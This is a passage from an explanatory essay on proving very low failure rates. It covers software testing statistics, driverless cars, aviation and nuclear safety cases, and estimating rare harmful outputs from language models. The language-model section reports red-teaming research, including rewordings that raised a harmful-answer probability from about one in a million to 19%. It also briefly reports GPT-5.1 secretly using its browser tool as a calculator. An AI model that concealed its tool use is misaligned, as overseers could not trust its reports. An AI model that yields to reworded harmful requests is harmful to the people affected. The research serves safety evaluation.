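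Daniels and Tudor concluded that engineers should not trust many statistical models of software failure, since software does not wear out and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur. The usual reply is that nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive, because the program's surroundings are unpredictable even if the program itself may be predictable. That seems right, and language models add more randomness because they normally choose their words partly by chance. Still, the examples show that a record without failures supports claims only about conditions like those in which it was collected.

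### A billion hours

American guidance for airliners requires catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

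By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years, and 1,000 units would need about 340. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, gives the same figure, and 4.6 billion hours for 99% confidence. Aviation regulators certify flight software without such tests, by examining how engineers designed and checked it.

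In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether engineers could avoid the wait. Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or one in 10 billion per hour. If a system just met this target, testers running one unit should expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, to see a single failure. With 10,000 units, they should expect to wait 114 years.

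Extrapolating from the bugs that engineers have already fixed may not provide a shortcut, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

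Engineers could also build redundancy into the software, with separate teams writing three versions of a program and the computer following the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, any given pair fails together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and testers would only have to show that each version fails no more than once in a million runs.

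The calculation depends on independence, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible test could establish it. Without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To rule out shared failures, testers would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, and the engineers would think the system hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

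Experiments have found that versions tend to fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are hard for everyone, so where one team's program fails, another's is more likely to fail too. Redundancy can still help, but much less than the calculation above assumes. Daniels and Tudor cited a later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, which found that a majority vote among three versions cut failures by a factor of five to nine on average.

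Testing takes less time for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in 16 days. They doubted this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and someone also has to check that each answer is correct.

### How much confidence comes from elsewhere

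Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far ahead a clean record allows anyone to look. They considered an observer who knows almost nothing about a program beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the program runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer should put the probability that it runs for a further time *t* at:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of another clean period of equal length is therefore only 50%, and the chance of one ten times as long is 9%. The observer can be 95% confident of a further clean period only a nineteenth as long as the record, which is about 53 hours after 1,000 clean hours. This is consistent with the rule of three, by which the same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, because a rate well under that limit could easily cause a failure before the record doubled.

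An observer with good reason to trust the program can predict further ahead, but most of the confidence then comes from that trust. Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. In their example, the observer already gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

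A developer's track record is one source of such trust. If nobody knew anything about a method beforehand, and all *n* systems built with it have been reliable enough, the probability that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

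In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found the basic message of their earlier work still valid. Faster computers could simulate far more operation, but assessors then had to worry about whether the simulator was accurate and whether the program that checked the results could recognise a failure. They objected that some readers took their work to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also objected to its use in defending certification without numbers on the grounds that the numbers were unobtainable. They thought a calculation was useful even if it revealed that the grounds for confidence were weak.

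Later researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference, which lets assessors use prior evidence without claiming to know more than they do. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) observes that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. Suppose an expert is 99.9% confident that an emergency shutdown system fails less than once in a million demands, but knows nothing about how the system behaves if that claim is wrong. In that case the system could fail every time, so the overall probability of failure could be about one in a thousand, and testing the one-in-a-million claim more precisely would not reduce it.

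### Driverless cars

Road travel in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used that rate to calculate how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show that they are safe. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If some deaths occur, as expected, showing that the cars' death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about 5 billion miles.

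Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same question. They imagined an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. That confidence might come from simulations and a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately. The assessor has no view about how the other 10% is distributed, so the method uses the distribution that makes the car look least safe. The worst case here is a car barely more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record.

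The assessor then needs only 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car is as safe as a human driver. A car with the human death rate would have a 47% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone, so the clean record roughly doubles the odds in the car's favour, from 9:1 to 19:1. The requirement is this low almost entirely because the assessor started out 90% confident. With an initial confidence of only 10%, it rises to 476 million miles, well above RAND's figure. The method is useful because it shows how much the requirement depends on the initial confidence, but somebody still has to justify that confidence.

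Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about as far as RAND's calculation required. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national average, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. The comparison is rough because the average includes country roads and freeways, while Waymo operates mainly in cities. On deaths alone, the record is too short to establish that the cars are safer than human drivers.

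The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because crashes that injure people are far more common than crashes that kill them. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This makes a lower death rate likely too, if the cars avoid the worst crashes about as well as ordinary ones. But a rare fault that caused only very severe crashes would hardly change the injury figure.

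Waymo also changed its software and expanded to new places while collecting those miles. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old record counts after such a change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million clean miles, and the company then updates its software or moves it to another city. If the assessor is certain that the change did not make the car more dangerous, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original test required, because that test started with 90% confidence in the car's design, whereas the assessor knows only that the updated car is probably no worse.

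The record of Waymo's driverless cars on city streets did not guarantee that they would handle roadworks on a freeway safely. Fortune reported that California barred the cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, and that the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that nobody was hurt.

### Ten thousand clean tests of a language model

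A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations without a harmful answer can claim, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 3 in 10,000. If the model goes on to hold a billion conversations, that limit allows for as many as 300,000 harmful ones. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests. Computers can run the conversations in parallel, but people could not read all the answers, so an automated judge would have to check them. If it missed nine out of ten harmful answers, the limit would be ten times higher.

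Many tests record only one answer to each question, although a model may answer differently the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always selected the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it selected words partly at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the model that gave harmful answers least often, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

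Researchers can use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each test query, even if it had not done so. They then measured how the probability for the worst query, *q*, grew as they added queries. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that −ln(−ln *q*) rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

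As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The pattern then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee harmful answers even if no test had produced one yet.

Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer. Across all the settings, the method underestimated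 the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Their predictions of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. They assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean forecasting six orders of magnitude beyond it. They expected the method to work at that scale, but a pattern that holds up to 100,000 queries could break down before a billion.

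Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the underlying probabilities from fewer answers. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, collected answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and depends on the automated judge. The experiments did not cover reasoning models or conversations with more than one turn.

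The same experiments showed that the wording of a request can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Thousands of harmless answers to the original wording would not have revealed this. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case among wordings they had set aside, but those came from the same collection as the ones they had studied. An attacker searches for the worst wording instead of drawing at random from a collection.

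Other methods are appearing quickly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model but repeatedly shifted effort towards partial answers that seemed likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but for a single word or word fragment rather than a whole harmful answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at a very early stage.

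OpenAI has addressed the assumption that tests resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which the company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. According to AlgeriaTech News, the estimates of how often the new model would misbehave were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, although some were off by a factor of about ten. The method also revealed that GPT-5.1 secretly used its browser tool as a calculator, a problem nobody had been looking for. Outsiders do not have such conversations, and OpenAI has cautioned that older public collections may not reveal the same failures.

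The simulation cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* therefore describes traditional tests, which look for a particular danger, as better suited to rare but severe risks.

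## Aviation: analysing the design for each listed failure

Manufacturers assess the safety of a new airliner by analysing its design, because they could not fly it for 3 billion hours before selling it. They list the ways in which the aircraft's systems could fail, grade how bad each failure would be, and show that the worst ones are extremely unlikely. The result is a long list of bounded claims, each about one kind of failure. No regulator asks for proof that the aircraft will never crash.

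In the United States the rule is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised in August 2024. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply. Engineers begin with the aircraft's functions, such as braking or measuring airspeed, and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. One of the FAA's examples is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of any prediction. Engineers can list these failures and their effects on a flight without listing every bug that could cause them.

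The engineers then grade each of these outcomes, which the FAA calls failure conditions. The worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
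| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Data on how often components fail are imprecise, so for the two worst grades the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit. It is much stricter about single failures. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and engineers must assume that any one component could fail on any flight. The exceptions are narrow. Engineers may disregard a failure that any experienced person would dismiss as unrealistic, but they may not use a probability calculation to justify this. They also need not combine a single failure with extremely rare operating or weather conditions. Separate rules cover some other failures, such as some flight control jams and bursting engine rotors.

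Ground, simulator and flight tests help establish what a failure would do to the aircraft. Engineers estimate the probability of that failure using calculation and judgment.

### The one-in-a-billion limit

The limit dates from the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that accidents of this kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours on the new aircraft. Checking that all the catastrophic failure conditions together stayed below that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and divided the total equally:

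1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Two of these three numbers were rough estimates and the third was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident in a million hours, the same rate as all causes combined in the 1960s. The FAA has still kept the limit, reasoning that aircraft certified under it have been acceptably safe in service. It also warns that meeting the limit for a failure is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

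### Fault trees and shared causes

Engineers usually calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure condition with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to the component failures that could produce it. If any one of several failures would cause the outcome, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small. If the outcome requires all of the failures together, they multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

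Suppose an aircraft loses control of its elevators, the surfaces that raise and lower its nose, only if both the main controller and its backup fail. The main controller fails once in a million hours. The backup fails equally often, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 1,000 flight hours. The probability that the backup is already broken when the crew needs it is therefore at most about 1,000 in a million, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying gives:

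1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The design just meets the limit, and nobody had to test anything for a billion hours. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in a million by running many controllers at once or by examining the records of similar ones.

Now suppose both controllers sit beneath the same pipe, which leaks once in 10 million hours and disables them both. The leak adds 1 in 10 million to the 1 in a billion, so the total is about 100 times the limit. Making each controller ten times more reliable would hardly help, because it would reduce only the 1 in a billion. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and its fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which were supposed to back one another up. The crew steered with the remaining engines and reached an airport, but 112 people died.

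The FAA requires the manufacturer to show that failures are independent. It treats any set of failures not shown to be independent as a single failure, which must not cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Engineers therefore examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They also consider outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several components at once. These studies depend on people thinking of each shared cause, and multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures does not account for a cause they miss.

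Hidden failures, like that of the backup controller, were a main reason for the 2024 revision. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the old rules could allow an aircraft to fly with an undetected fault when one more failure would cause an accident. For example, a hidden fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a second failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours together meet the one-in-a-billion limit. But passengers on an aircraft that already has the hidden fault face a risk of 1 in 10,000 every hour. Manufacturers must now remove such faults where practical. Where they cannot, they must limit the fault's probability to about 1 in 1,000 and the remaining failure's to about 1 in 100,000 per hour. The backup controller would pass this test too.

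### Software

Fault trees work for hardware because parts wear out or break at random, and two electrically isolated copies rarely fail at the same time. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes, and Knight and Leveson found that even separately written versions tend to fail together. *Design for Validation* (Johnson and Butler, 1991) explains that engineers can therefore multiply failure probabilities for hardware but not for design errors.

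Regulators therefore do not ask for a probability that the software contains a fatal error. They ask how carefully the manufacturer developed it. The FAA accepts an industry standard for this, DO-178C, which grades software by the worst failure condition it could contribute to:

- Level A: catastrophic
- Level B: hazardous
- Level C: major
- Level D: minor
- Level E: no effect on safety

Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level D only 26, and level E none. Developers must trace requirements to the code that implements them, and account for any code that doesn't trace to a requirement. At level A, people who did not produce the work do much of the checking. The tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the brakes when the wheels are turning and the engines are idling, the testers have to show that changing either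 condition alone changes whether the brakes deploy.

This evidence is about the development process and relates only indirectly to the failure rate. Nobody has shown that level A development produces software that fails less than once in a billion hours. Johnson and Butler quoted Brian Perry, a senior British regulator, who admitted that his agency could not fully verify that the Airbus A320's software had no errors, saying, "It's not satisfactory, but it's a fact of life". Following the standard should still remove many errors, and it gives the regulator something to inspect. But most of the standard's objectives concern whether the code meets the requirements, so software can satisfy those objectives and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong.

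### The Boeing 737 MAX

The requirements were wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger and further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

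Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They graded the failure as major in normal flight, because they assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this grade allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the pilot's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to find the cause among several alarms while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result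 catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. That December the agency's risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. If each aircraft flew 80,000 hours, a failure exactly at the one-in-a-billion limit would cause, on average, less than half a crash across the whole fleet. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

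Boeing had listed the failure that caused both crashes but graded it too leniently because it misjudged how pilots would respond. The rest of the analysis was based on that grade. A correct grade would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, without any calculation. When the aircraft returned to service, MCAS compared the readings from both sensors.

Congress responded in 2020 by telling the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots' response times. Under the FAA's new guidance, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning, and consider what happens if they respond wrongly or not at all. The agency still does not think anyone can put a useful probability on pilot error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may treat the pilots' response as successful. This method is safer than Boeing's only if the people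 checking the assumption reproduce the confusion of a real emergency.

### Calculation and experience

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that such calculations cannot justify confidence in airliners. Every test and model depends on judgments about which conditions matter and whether the test resembles real flight, and a small error in those judgments can make a claim of one in a billion worthless. Downer accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable and that experts have good reason to think so, but attributes this to history. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, airlines fly them for many millions of hours, and investigators study each accident so that engineers can remove its cause. On this view, a radically new design would not deserve the same confidence even if its calculations were equally good.

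Concorde offers some support for this argument. Regulators devised the limits for Concorde, which was unlike any other airliner, and the whole fleet flew fewer than 300,000 hours. Even without a fatal accident, those hours would have shown only that fatal accidents were rarer than about one in 100,000 hours. In fact, one Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000 after debris on the runway burst a tyre.

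The best reply is that the analysis improves the design even if nobody believes the final number. An engineer drawing the fault tree may discover that two backups share a power supply, and can then separate them. The FAA also requires engineering judgment alongside the numbers, and for simple, conventional systems it may accept a good service record in place of a calculation. New designs have also done well before they had long service records. Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, the 777, flew for 18 years before its first fatal crash in 2013. Downer could answer that the 777 borrowed heavily from earlier aircraft. This is true, and it makes it hard to say how much of the 777's safety came from analysis and how much from earlier designs.

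The 737 MAX counts against relying too much on either analysis or service experience. It was a modest revision of a design that had flown since 1967, the sort of change that Downer's argument favours, but the older models' record provided no evidence about MCAS, the flight-control software added for the MAX. Experience with an old version supports a new one only as far as someone can show that the changes do not matter, and that takes analysis. Still, Downer seems right that nobody could justify a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by calculation alone. His argument implies that safety will be hard to demonstrate for any technology whose developers replace their designs every few months, because they rarely have time to build up a comparable record.

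### Machine learning

Machine learning undermines the method that aviation uses for software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace a neural network's numerical weights back to written requirements, as they can with lines of ordinary code. Test coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests exercised, is also uninformative because every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The FAA accepts on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

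The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by writing general standards first. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules. The main addition is "learning assurance", which extends careful development to data and training. Developers have to show that their data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, test the network on data kept separate from training, and check that it still works under small disturbances. They also have to quantify how well its performance will carry over to new inputs. EASA has funded research into how developers could do this in practice.

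According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept any machine-learning component that needs level A or B assurance, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Developers cannot avoid this restriction by making the component a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the agency will begin with supervised learning only, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answers. EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it will not allow certified systems to keep learning during operation, so developers have to retrain them offline and put each new version through a controlled process.

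The agency has since started to consider some of what it left out. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft technical guidance for consultation, covering reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The draft did not approve any such use. EASA (2026) still listed large language models as an emerging technology on the agenda for a conference it planned for September.

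The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications, and also wants to begin with systems that stop learning before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe an early example from the company, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a function that needs only level D assurance because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA agreed on what evidence Collins should provide about the network's design, training data and test results.

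This network's only output is a recommended altitude, so engineers could assess the effect of a bad recommendation without predicting every mistake the network could make. They found that the effect would be minor. The safety case depends on the network's narrow function and on a pilot who can reject its advice. A general-purpose model has no such short list of functions to assess, and after the 737 MAX crashes, a developer who relies on users to catch the model's mistakes should have to show that users actually catch them.

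## Nuclear power: calculating the frequency of accidents

Nuclear regulators cannot wait for experience to show that a reactor is safe. The accident they most want to prevent is a core meltdown that releases radioactive material, and they hope never to see one. They license plants based on engineering rules and, increasingly, on a calculation of how often such an accident would happen. There have been only a handful of core meltdowns worldwide, but these are enough for a rough check on the calculations.

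### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", a phrase that Congress did not define. Before licensing a plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find reasonable assurance that it will operate without endangering the public. SB 1047 also used the phrase "reasonable assurance" until August 2024, and critics complained that nobody knew what it meant. Nuclear regulators gradually gave the phrase a meaning by writing detailed rules for plants. The NRC presumes that a plant that follows the rules provides adequate protection, but it can demand more if it learns of a new hazard.

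In the early years of nuclear power, nobody could calculate the risk of an accident. Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), published by the NRC, recounts that the NRC's predecessor told Congress in 1956 that safety depended on recognising all possible accidents that could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity, making them improbable enough, and protecting the public if one happened anyway. Engineers analysed a few severe hypothetical accidents using pessimistic assumptions. They also used several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that no single failure would expose the public. Regulators judged whether a plant was safe without estimating the remaining risk.

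American courts have accepted that some risk remains. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), the D.C. Circuit upheld the licence of the Maine Yankee plant because the evidence gave reasonable assurance that its small addition to background radiation would not jeopardise public health. The court went further in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), striking down a rule that let the NRC weigh costs when deciding whether to order safety improvements at plants that already had licences. It held that the NRC may not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it asks for more than that. It added that the required level "almost certainly will not" be zero risk, and noted that the Supreme Court had taken the same approach in the Benzene case.

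### The safety goals

In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission recommended that the NRC explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be, and in 1986 the agency adopted two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
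- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new types of reactor converts these into annual risks of 1 in 2 million for early death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

Checking a plant against these goals requires forecasting the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation, so the NRC usually relies on two simpler limits. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (years of one reactor's operation). A large early release, one that could kill people nearby before they have time to leave, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. The 1986 policy also suggested a limit of once in a million reactor-years for any "large release". After years of trying to define the term, the NRC's staff concluded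 that any definition would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals, and the NRC abandoned the attempt in 1993.

The NRC treats all these numbers as goals. In 1990 it considered the calculations too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough and whether changes to a plant are acceptable. The goals leave out sabotage because the NRC saw no basis for measuring that risk.

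The limit on core damage partly reflects what engineers can demonstrate. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed it in 1980, along with a separate limit on releases after a meltdown. Given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures, the committee doubted that anyone could show with very high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

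In the 1986 policy, the NRC also wrote that it aimed for reasonable assurance that severe damage to a reactor's core "will not occur" at any American plant. Meeting the limit on core damage would not provide that assurance. If 100 reactors, about as many as the United States has, each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about 33%.

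### Tolerable risk in Britain

Britain sets a ceiling on risk and requires operators to keep reducing the risk even when it is below that ceiling. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, first published in 1988, the Health and Safety Executive proposed that no member of the public should face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from any large industrial plant. It suggested a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for a new nuclear station. At around 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators do not usually press for further reductions.

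Between the ceiling and that level, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A nuclear operator that could halve a small risk cheaply must therefore do so, even if the plant is already well below the ceiling. In the United States, the NRC may order such improvements but does not have to.

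British law also requires defendants to prove a negative. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to take reasonably practicable precautions must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The employer need only prove this on the balance of probabilities, and can do so by listing the available precautions and explaining why it rejected each one. It can still lose if the prosecution names a sensible precaution that the employer never considered.

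An operator also needs realistic estimates of risk to know which precautions matter most. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gave an example with three components. A system fails if component C fails, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100. If engineers assume that the program almost never fails, C appears to be the main danger and they will spend their money on it. If the lowest failure probability they can justify for the program is 1 in 100, the chance that it and the backup both fail is 1 in 10,000, ten times the chance that C fails. An implausibly optimistic estimate can therefore lead engineers to work on the wrong component as well as to underestimate the total risk.

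### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. They first list initiating events, which are disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power. They then estimate how often each occurs, mostly from operating records.

Analysts draw an event tree for each initiating event. The tree starts with that event and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, so each path is a possible accident sequence that ends in a safe shutdown or a damaged core. The probability at each branch often comes from a fault tree, the method aircraft engineers use to combine component failures. Analysts add estimates of how often operators would make mistakes, based on simulator exercises, past events and judgment.

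In a hypothetical example, a plant loses its connection to the grid. The reactor shuts down automatically, but the fuel keeps producing heat and will melt without cooling water. Two diesel generators supply the electricity the main pumps need. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's steam can take over.

| Step in the sequence | Frequency or probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | Once in 25 years |
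| Both diesel generators fail | 1 in 500 |
| The steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 20 |
| Nobody restores power before the core overheats | 1 in 4 |

Multiplying these gives the frequency of the whole sequence:

1/25 × 1/500 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/1,000,000 per year

Analysts must estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have already happened. A storm violent enough to cut off the grid, for example, may also slow the repairs.

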